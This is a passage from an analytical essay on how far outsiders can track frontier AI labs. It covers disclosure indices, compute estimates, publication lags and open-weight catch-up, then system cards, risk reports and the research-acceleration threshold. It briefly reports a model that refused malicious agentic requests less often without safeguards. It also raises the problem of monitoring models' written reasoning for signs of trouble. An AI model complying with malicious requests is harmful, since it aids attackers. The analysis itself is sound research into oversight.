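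Outsiders have had to use other evidence to estimate training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than 60 times the figure for GPT-3. That may well be about right, but the estimate rests on unofficial accounts of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, because the technical report doesn't give enough information to derive it.

When a report omits a model's architecture, readers can misestimate its training compute even if they know the parameter count. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the estimate must use the number of parameters active for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Someone who knew only the total would overestimate the training compute by a factor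 of about 18.

Sometimes a company doesn't state its training compute but discloses another fact that lets readers estimate it. Meta reported that pre-training for Llama 4 took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 2.66 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and large runs tend to achieve 30% to 50% of that maximum, so the total is around 10²⁵ FLOP. Wan and colleagues count this disclosure as a step backwards because Meta had earlier stated the number of chips as well as the type, but chip-hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating compute.

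Even a perfect estimate of this kind covers only the final training run. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which $2 million went to the final pre-training run. The rest paid for data processing, searches for good training settings, and later training and its experiments. Frontier labs may divide their budgets quite differently, but they don't report this experimental spending, which a reader interested in the pace of research would want to know.

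### Better methods or more computing power

A model can improve because its makers used more computing power or because they used it better. Researchers often express this with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a lab's new model performs as well as one trained with last year's methods on 100 times as much compute as last year's model. If the lab used 50 times as much compute, its methods have become twice as efficient. If it used only 5 times as much, they have become 20 times as efficient, and the lab has probably made a major discovery. The benchmark scores would be the same in both cases, so an outsider also needs to know the compute to tell them apart.

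The GPT-3 paper was unusually helpful because it reported eight models trained with the same method, so the differences between them showed the effect of scale alone. A later lab with a different method could compare its own results with GPT-3's curve of performance against scale. Outsiders could make the same comparison if the lab disclosed its compute.

Estimates of efficiency gains across the field are very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to an annual gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times, which compounds over three years to between about 6 and 147 times. The threefold annual gain in Anthropic's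 worked example is within the annual range, but so are twofold and fivefold gains.

Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations from those years in small experiments and found that they accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. A review of other published innovations left the total below 100. Most of the difference seems to come from the switch to Transformers, whose advantage over the design they replaced grows with the size of the training run. Allowing for this brought the total to nearly 7,000. If the paper is right, efficiency gains depend on scale, and outsiders need to know how large a run was before they can say how much a method helped.

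Secrecy didn't cause all this disagreement, because both studies cover a period when researchers could find the size and training data of many important models. Outsiders have less information about the newest frontier models, and compute figures inferred from benchmark scores can't replace the missing details.

Reasoning time and data quality have also made the separation harder since GPT-3. Reasoning models can score higher by working on a problem for longer, so part of a gain may come from compute used after training. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, told Wan and colleagues how much compute and time their models needed for a specified task. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes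 this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

These omissions make it harder to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. If a lab's models became good at research, one of the first effects would probably be a faster rise in algorithmic efficiency, because new data centres take years to build. Without the missing information, that rise is the hardest quantity to estimate.

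### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' index gives a company one point for each of 100 facts it adequately discloses about its flagship foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. Of these facts, 34 concern how the model was made, including data, compute and methods. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

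IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral dropped from 55 to 18.

About half of the 17-point fall in the average comes from the addition of four companies in 2025: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They averaged 21.5, compared with 49 for the nine returning companies, and so lowered the overall average by about 8.5 points. Among the returning companies, the eight for which Wan and colleagues give exact changes lost an average of 5.75 points, and the ninth, AI21 Labs, slipped slightly. The few remaining points presumably reflect the departure of companies that scored well in 2024.

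The loss of roughly six points doesn't cleanly measure growing secrecy either, because the team rewrote most of the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made some of the others stricter. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5 and Google by 6, but because the test was harder, they may be no less open than before. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher, and Anthropic did so in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral fell partly because its flagship in the 2024 edition was a small model that anyone could download, while its flagship in 2025 was closed.

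Facts that companies once disclosed and now withhold support the second premise more directly than the average does, though there are only a few examples. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs reported the training compute of its 2024 flagship, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but not that of its successor. Meta described its training stages and objectives less fully than before.

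For frontier labs, the low level of disclosure is more striking than the trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models, while IBM earned all 34. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on compute, which includes how a company divides its computing power among its teams. Chan and colleagues had hoped that outsiders could use public sources to estimate something similar as an indicator of research automation. DeepSeek did disclose its allocation, so a company with a competitive model can publish this information.

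The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues expect the next one to show developers disclosing more about their training data, because the European Union now requires those who offer models there to publish a summary of it, with penalties from August 2026.

A company can score well on another scale without revealing its methods. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used language models to grade public documentation in *AI Transparency Atlas* and gave xAI about 80%, although for different models. They weighted safety information most heavily. Architecture, training data, data processing, hardware and the models a system derives from account for only 20 of their 100 points, so a company could leave out all five and still score 80.

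### Missing fields across the industry

Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI covers many more models in less detail. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased training code. By 2023 most developers were withholding their code, and in 2025 they withheld it for most notable models.

The omissions have also distorted the record of how models have grown. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks they probably understate the growth because frontier labs have stopped reporting their counts. Estimated training compute kept rising over the same period.

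The same gap affects comparisons between countries. American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI cautions that nobody can fully confirm this for recent years because the American developers haven't reported their figures.

Downloadable models are only a partial exception. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI, although some of their developers publish detailed reports on methods.

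### Reasons for leaving things out

Labs have reasonable arguments for these omissions. Google told the index's researchers that compute and parameter counts, combined with a description of the architecture and data, could reveal its approach to competitors or help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It also worried that people who knew its data sources might try to poison them with harmful material. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said only that the information was proprietary.

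Google's argument about compute is credible, because if an analyst can use these numbers to work out how efficient Google's methods are, OpenAI can too. But the argument also implies that the missing details are informative. Even if a lab is right to withhold them, its report is weaker evidence of its methods than the GPT-3 paper was of OpenAI's.

It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a lab is withholding details for safety, because a lab that feared helping reckless developers would withhold much the same facts as one that feared only losing customers. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details about GPT-4. Companies facing copyright lawsuits also have an incentive to say little about where their training data came from.

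IBM's near-perfect score shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. I don't think it shows that OpenAI could do so with as little harm to its business. IBM sells to other companies, which want assurances about where a model came from, and its flagship in the index isn't a frontier model that rivals are eager to copy.

Defenders can also point out, mostly correctly, that benchmark results still show how capable a model is at release. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published capability evaluations, and customers can run their own tests on any model they can use. According to the GPT-4 report, the model scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. Outsiders could see from those scores that OpenAI had made a big advance, even without knowing GPT-4's parameter count.

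Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce their published evaluations exactly, so small differences between labs' scores are somewhat suspect. Scores from successive releases can still show roughly how quickly a lab's public models are improving, but not how much of the improvement came from using more chips or how strong the lab's unreleased models are.

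## How long results stay inside a lab

A lab that withholds a result rarely keeps it secret for good. The lab may announce it later, or someone else may find and publish it. How much outsiders miss depends on how long this takes and how much progress the lab makes in the meantime.

### Two ways a secret can end

Publication lag is the time between when a lab gets a result and when it discloses that result publicly. Rediscovery lag is the time between when a lab makes an unpublished discovery and when others independently make and publish the same discovery. A result stays secret for the shorter of the two lags. If a lab plans to publish a method after 12 months, but a university group finds and publishes it after 5, the method stays secret for 5 months.

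Rediscovery helps outsiders only if a rival that finds the method also publishes it. Suppose rivals find a particular method at random, one every six months on average, and one in three of them publishes it. The first rival then has the method after an average of six months, but the public gets it after an average of 18. Several leading labs can therefore have a method long before outsiders read about it, and if none of them publishes it, rediscovery never makes it public.

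A lab can reveal a model's capability soon after achieving it but disclose the method behind it much later or never, since the lab can use a method without announcing it.

### Five dated cases

| Case | Inside the lab by | Public by | Lag | Basis for the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | The company's statement |
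| Q* and o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023, project under way | 12 September 2024 | About 10 months | Press reports |
| Chinchilla scaling results (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Unknown | March 2022, from DeepMind | Unknown | One outsider's account |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule (Google) | May 2024 or earlier | 14 May 2025 | More than 12 months | The company's statement |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026, internal use | 7 April 2026 | 42 days | The company's statement |

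OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts 218 days from then until the model's release. OpenAI spent much of that time testing and refining GPT-4, so it did not have the finished version for all seven months. But its staff knew it was much stronger than the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

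The dates for o1 are less certain. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the lag at ten months. He counts from November 2023, by which time Q* existed, to o1's release in September 2024. The lag would be longer if the project began earlier, and shorter if OpenAI reached o1's level of performance only shortly before the release.

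Chinchilla was a DeepMind model, and people use its name for the scaling results in the paper that introduced it. DeepMind found that labs had been training models that were too large on too little text, and that the best use of a fixed amount of compute was roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than 2. By this rule, the compute that went into GPT-3 would have been better spent on a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens:

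6 × (51 × 10⁹) × (1.02 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these results before DeepMind published them, and that outsiders could have used them to predict AI progress. He gives no date and cites no document, so the claim is hard to check. If he is right, at least two labs had found these results and had not disclosed them, and outsiders learned of them only because a third lab published.

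The longest documented delay involves AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. When Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system, Google had already been using one of the system's results, a rule for scheduling work in its data centres, for over a year. That is more than twice the six-month embargo DeepMind's scientists described to the Financial Times.

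The scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up one heavily used step in training Gemini by 23%. This shortened training by 1%, which implies that the step took only about 5% of the training time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's worked example, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. Google waited a long time to disclose these gains, which were real but did not put it far ahead.

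The announcement was more informative about the pace of research. Google DeepMind reported that optimising such a step now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Outsiders could have guessed part of this earlier, because the company had published a simpler predecessor in 2023 that searched for single functions.

Open-source versions such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve appeared after AlphaEvolve was announced, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Others could therefore copy the idea once they had read about it, but this isn't evidence that anyone was about to discover it independently, so AlphaEvolve's rediscovery lag is unknown.

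Claude Mythos Preview has the most precise dates. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. The most capable model in the company's latest risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone relying on Anthropic's documents in March would have underestimated the company's best model.

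Outsiders learned much less about how Anthropic had made the model. In a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the company credited the gains it could identify to human research but withheld the details as "research-sensitive". The publication lag was 42 days for the model's capability, but it is unknown when, if ever, Anthropic will publish the advance behind it.

### Whether outsiders now wait longer

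The third premise of the case against papers was that labs publish late relative to the time between model generations. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the leading labs released a model every 213 days on average in the early scaling period and every 120 days once reasoning models had appeared. In the latest period, OpenAI and Anthropic released one every 51 days.

GPT-4's lag of 218 days was about equal to one interval between releases. Mythos Preview's lag of 42 days was about four-fifths of the more recent, shorter interval. Judging by these two cases, outsiders don't wait longer than before to learn about new capabilities, even relative to the faster pace of releases.

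The comparison is rough because one lag begins at the end of training and the other at the start of internal use, and because a lab that releases models more often may improve them less each time. Mythos Preview was also unusual, because Anthropic published its evaluations without offering the model for general sale. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February and count 114 days until the release of Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as a configuration of a newer model, so the 114 days measure how long the public waited for a comparable product, not how long Mythos Preview stayed secret.

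The premise that labs keep results internal is better supported for methods. Google had used AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for at least 360 days before announcing it, and the main methods behind GPT-4 and Mythos Preview are still unpublished.

### Why the same delay hides more when research is faster

Suppose some measure of capability doubles every T months. During a lag of L months, it grows by a factor of

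2^(L/T)

This is how far the lab's internal models are ahead of what outsiders can see, provided that progress is smooth.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 months (42 days) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

If a lab waits one doubling time before publishing, its internal capability is twice what outsiders can see. If research speeds up so that capability doubles every two months instead of every seven, a lab that used to publish after seven months would have to publish after two to keep that gap the same.

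METR's time horizon is one measure that has behaved roughly like this. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Delaney and Acharya (2025) reported in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and that time horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a lab with a six-month lag would have an internal model with a horizon of a little over three and a half hours. If the horizon doubled every two months, the internal model's horizon would be 16 hours.

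Estimates of the more recent doubling time range from about three to four months. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can say with much confidence how quickly the best models are improving on this measure.

GPT-4's lag hid a factor of about 2, assuming a seven-month doubling time, and the lag for Mythos Preview hid a factor of about 1.3, assuming a four-month doubling time. By this calculation, a reader in March 2026 was better informed about the best models than a reader in early 2023, even though research had sped up. But the formula understates what a lag hides if the lag covers a sudden jump, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in capability than most earlier releases.

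Outsiders can also get T wrong, because they estimate it from models that labs have already disclosed. If AI systems began to speed up research inside one lab, its doubling time might fall from seven months to two before any of the resulting models became public. An outsider who still assumed seven months would calculate that a six-month lag put the lab's internal models ahead of its public ones by a factor of 1.8, when the actual factor would be 8.

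### The case that outsiders miss little

Shlegeris makes the best case that labs have few important secrets. He estimates that, for the purpose of making AI go well, the private information that comes with a job at a frontier lab would be about as useful to him as knowing now what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. He says he informally asked staff at AI companies the same question, and their median answer was similar.

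One of his reasons is that employees know less than outsiders imagine. They see only their own company's secrets, and often not all of those, so they wait for news of a competitor's discoveries like everyone else. They can also misjudge what they do know. ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 surprised staff at American labs.

He also thinks labs no longer have much time to hide a strong model. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 to itself for seven months because nobody else had anything comparable. Competitors are now much closer, so a lab that waits that long may lose customers to a rival's model.

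Shlegeris considers technical methods the least important kind of secret for his purposes. Most of what he wants to know about misaligned AI doesn't depend on a model's exact architecture, and outsiders can learn about many aspects of training from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He would benefit more from inside information about how labs train their models to be safe and how managers react to bad news.

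That ranking limits how far his estimate applies to the three unknowns. Someone who wants to forecast the pace of research would care much more about efficient training methods than he does, and might consider a lab job worth more than 2.5 months of foresight. He is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he talks to lab employees all the time and they occasionally leak what seems to be important proprietary information. An academic who only reads papers and system cards would be further behind.

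An average can also hide rare but important secrets. An employee might learn almost nothing useful in most months and then learn, a year before outsiders do, that a new way of training works. Shlegeris acknowledges that there have been several such secrets. One was that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason in words would be very effective. He has heard that OpenAI was secretive about this while wrongly assuming that the other companies already knew. Another was that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not produce massive gains on its own, which he thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders did. He suspects there are fewer secrets like these today, but outsiders can't easily check.

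He doesn't expect the gap to stay small, though it may shrink for a while as competition forces quicker releases. If one lab then gets clearly ahead because its AI systems speed up its research, it will have less reason to release its best models, and less information may get out through gossip. Two months would also cover much more progress by then. In the table above, a lag of 2.5 months hides a factor of 1.3 at a seven-month doubling time and 2.4 at a two-month one, even if labs become no more secretive.

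### Whether labs will keep their best models inside

In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya already thought the gap between companies' internal and public models would probably widen. They pointed out that leading models spend months inside a company before release, and that OpenAI had an unreleased model better at mathematics than the newly launched GPT-5. Google's engineers were using a coding assistant that was trained on the company's own data and unavailable to anyone else. As models become more useful for AI research, they argued, a company gains more by keeping them from its competitors, so some of the most capable systems may never be released.

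This is mainly an argument about incentives. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed at about the same time had similar expectations but saw incentives on both sides. Competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews. In 10, researchers mentioned that computing power is scarce and that a chip serving customers can't run experiments. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million.

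Financial pressure to release models also came up in 10 interviews. A start-up founder said that holding a model back is expensive for companies that need to raise another $20 billion every year. Participants mentioned possible government intervention in seven interviews, and in three they mentioned how hard it is to keep anything secret when employees change jobs and rivals find the same ideas. These counts show which arguments came to mind, not how strong they are. Only a small share of the 182 researchers invited took part, and only seven participants worked at a frontier lab at the time.

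Some researchers expected labs to release some models but keep their best ones private. Field and colleagues quote one who thought a company would train a very capable model, keep it, and use it to train cheaper models for sale. Outsiders would then see regular releases and rising benchmark scores, but not the company's best model. Rapid releases are therefore only limited evidence that a lab has nothing much stronger.

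A lab can also withhold a model from the public without keeping it secret. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale but published its evaluations within six weeks of first using it internally. The main reason it gave for restricting access was the model's ability to attack computer systems, not its value for research. So even if the majority in the interviews are right about which models labs will release, outsiders might still learn roughly how capable the unreleased ones are. But that would require labs to keep announcing models they don't sell, and judging by the researchers' arguments about competition, labs may not want to.

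### What open-weight developers reveal

A closed lab's methods can become public when another company discovers a similar method and explains it. Developers of open-weight models are the most likely to do this, because they have already given up much of the secrecy that closed labs try to protect. Outsiders can work out an open-weight model's size and architecture from its files, but not how it was trained, so the accompanying report matters.

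DeepSeek's report on V3, published in December 2024, is a good example. It gave the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens) as well as the 37 billion active parameters, so readers could calculate the training compute:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same total. The report also explained how DeepSeek divided work among the model's specialised parts and how it trained with less precise numbers to save computing power.

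In January 2025 DeepSeek published a report on R1, its reasoning model. The report described how rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems could teach it to reason at length, even without examples of human reasoning to imitate. OpenAI had released o1-preview four months earlier without explaining its training in comparable detail. Outsiders learned how to train such a model from DeepSeek, about 14 months after the first reports of Q*.

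R1 shows that one training method works, but not that OpenAI used it. Shlegeris still wishes he knew more about how the leading reasoning models are trained. For example, he can't tell how far training a model to give better final answers also changes the reasoning it writes beforehand, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble. Open-weight developers also withhold some details, such as the exact mixture of their training data.

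Closed labs sometimes publish this kind of report themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the architecture, pretraining and reasoning training of two open-weight models, including how OpenAI taught them to use more or less effort. The larger model was a good deal weaker than GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. It scores about 141 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5. OpenAI was willing to explain more about a model that would teach its competitors less than GPT-5 would.

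Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read DeepSeek's papers too, so it is safe to assume that they know methods at least as good as the best published ones, whether or not they use them. Open reports don't show how much more these labs know. When a method is published, a closed lab may have had it for two years already, or may have replaced it with something that no open-weight developer has found.

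### How far behind open models are

Benchmark scores give some idea of how quickly open-weight developers catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest earlier date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

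The method counts an open model as caught up if it beats the earlier leader in at least 5% of the repeated calculations used to account for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the earlier leader's, the lag rises from four months to six.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 at 150 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. At that point GPT-5 was more than eight months old and Gemini 3 Pro was five months old. K2.6 was therefore about eight months behind the frontier if the lag is the age of the model it had matched, or five months if the lag is how long the frontier had been ahead of it. Epoch AI's method is closer to the second.

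Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers can't see in advance. An informal analysis of 17 benchmarks compared when the first closed model and the first open model passed the same scores. It put the recent lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figures may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions confidential, and a badly configured service can lower a model's score. But the difference is large, and it is consistent with developers tuning their models to well-known public tests.

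Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three periods and find that the catch-up time roughly halved from each to the next. An open model took about eight and a half months to match o1-preview in the reasoning period, and just under five months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the current one. In the informal analysis, however, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 and has grown since.

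Both could be right. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open developers take to match the first important model of a period, but closed labs keep improving their models in the meantime. Open developers could match each of those first models sooner and still fall further behind the current best closed model.

### Matching a score without matching the method

All these comparisons measure from the date a closed lab releases a model, but rediscovery lag starts earlier, when the lab makes the discovery. If the internal work on o1 was ten months old at release, and an open model matched it eight and a half months later, the full delay was about a year and a half. Rivals also learn from a release that something is possible, and they can study the model. Catching up with a public product in four months is therefore poor evidence that anyone would find an unannounced method that quickly.

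Developers can sometimes match a stronger model without discovering the methods behind it. They do this through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers. Shlegeris thinks open-weight developers have probably done a lot of this, and that the gap in capability therefore understates how far behind their algorithms are. Distillation requires access to the stronger model. If labs keep their best models internal, open-weight developers won't be able to distill them when outsiders most need somebody to reproduce the labs' work.

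Models with similar scores can take very different amounts of computing power to train. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 11 times as high, although K2.5 scores less than two points lower. K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5, and if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, ordinary progress in algorithms would account for a factor of about 1.6 of that difference. Moonshot may have found unusually efficient methods, trained K2.5 on the outputs of stronger models, or tuned it to public benchmarks. The estimate for GPT-5 could also be wrong.

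Models with similar scores can also differ in usefulness. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Moonshot's later Kimi K3 may beat it on the set of benchmarks they assembled.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate leaves out models too new or too restricted to have enough public scores, and that leading labs don't always release their most capable models. On 1 April 2026, for example, an analyst comparing an open model such as Kimi K2.5 with a closed one such as GPT-5.4 Pro would have had to leave out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using for five weeks.

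## What system cards and risk reports add

Outsiders learned about Claude Mythos Preview from its system card, six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model. They could not have learned about it so soon from a research paper. System cards and risk reports are the best reason to think that outsiders still know a good deal about the labs, even though papers are less informative. The strength of that reason depends on which of a lab's statements outsiders can check.

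### What Anthropic reported about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and dated its system card the same day. These are the card's main findings on capability and risk.

| What Anthropic reported | Basis | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches or beats Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations | Test scores | Most of it, by running public tests on the released model |
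| It does at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card | Anthropic's own test suite | Some of it, although safeguards block many risky requests |
| It could help with known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones | Tests and judgement | Very little |
| It is far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers | Tests and judgement | Very little |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development | Internal measures | Nothing directly |
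| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | The August 2026 risk report | The published reasoning, but not all the data |

Outsiders learn most about the model that is for sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, and customers can test both claims. Outsiders mainly have to rely on Anthropic's word for the information in the last four rows of the table.

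Some of the findings were unflattering. When Anthropic tested its models as agents without their usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models tested. It also handled requests about surveillance and influence operations in long conversations worse than Opus 5 had. A company that wanted only to advertise would have left these results out, so they make the rest of the card somewhat more credible. But publishing them did Anthropic little harm, since they contain no information about its methods or unreleased models.

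Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with its finding on research automation. METR (2026) did some of that testing, with 10 business days of access and five tasks, one of which was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR tried to assess whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. However, METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The external tests therefore give the finding some support but don't confirm it.

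METR had publicly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because it thought the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the size of the staff survey, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Much of the other evidence came from internal tests and monitoring that METR described as non-public. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Anthropic did at least address a partial speed-up in the Opus 5.5 card.

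### The test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress in capabilities. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic wrote that it had measured no doubling that was both sustained and caused by AI. The company could therefore be below the threshold because progress had not doubled, because a doubling had not lasted, or because AI had not caused it.

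To measure pace, Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The acceleration is the number of points its models gain per year now, divided by the number they gained per year before:

acceleration = current points per year ÷ earlier points per year

The acceleration must also be sustained, meaning that the trend line becomes steeper and stays that way. Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds an extra 5 points at once. In the six months around its appearance, the index rises by 10 points instead of 5, so progress seems to have doubled. But in the next six months, it rises by only 5 points again.

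Finally, AI must be the cause. A lab might also move faster because it bought more chips or hired more people. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR later estimated that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its own contribution is

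1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

If credit is divided this way, Anthropic's total pace would have to reach 2.25 times its earlier pace before AI alone had doubled it. A lab could therefore be moving more than twice as fast as before and still truthfully report being under the threshold.

METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like a bigger acceleration than it was.

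### How the finding held up

Over the next seven weeks the estimates rose and Anthropic's position changed.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Pace compared with before | Anthropic's position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 times | Not met |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 times | |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | |
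| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended share prospectus | | Met |

The first two estimates come from the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The third comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR far more access than it had for Opus 5.5. METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included models Anthropic had not released. As thezvi concedes, a reader looking only at the released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

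The fourth estimate, from the card for Mythos 5.2, is very close to the threshold. Anthropic wrote that a change of slope fitted its data better than the one-time jump it had reported before. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected to the conclusion that the model had not met the threshold, because 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave a figure of 2 or more. Anthropic therefore could not confidently rule out a doubling, although the refits don't translate exactly into a 32% probability.

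A day later Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. The policy applies when the company either observes or expects the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both documents can be true, since the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. That is a fair reading, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on her colleagues' report and the text of the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

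Anyone who read only the card would have learned that the company was still under the threshold, shortly before it announced the opposite. The prospectus also deserves more weight than an ordinary announcement, because a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus.

The Opus 5.5 finding that the pace of progress had not doubled was probably right when Anthropic published it. But the more important news was that Anthropic already thought progress was at least 50% faster than before.

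### OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days.

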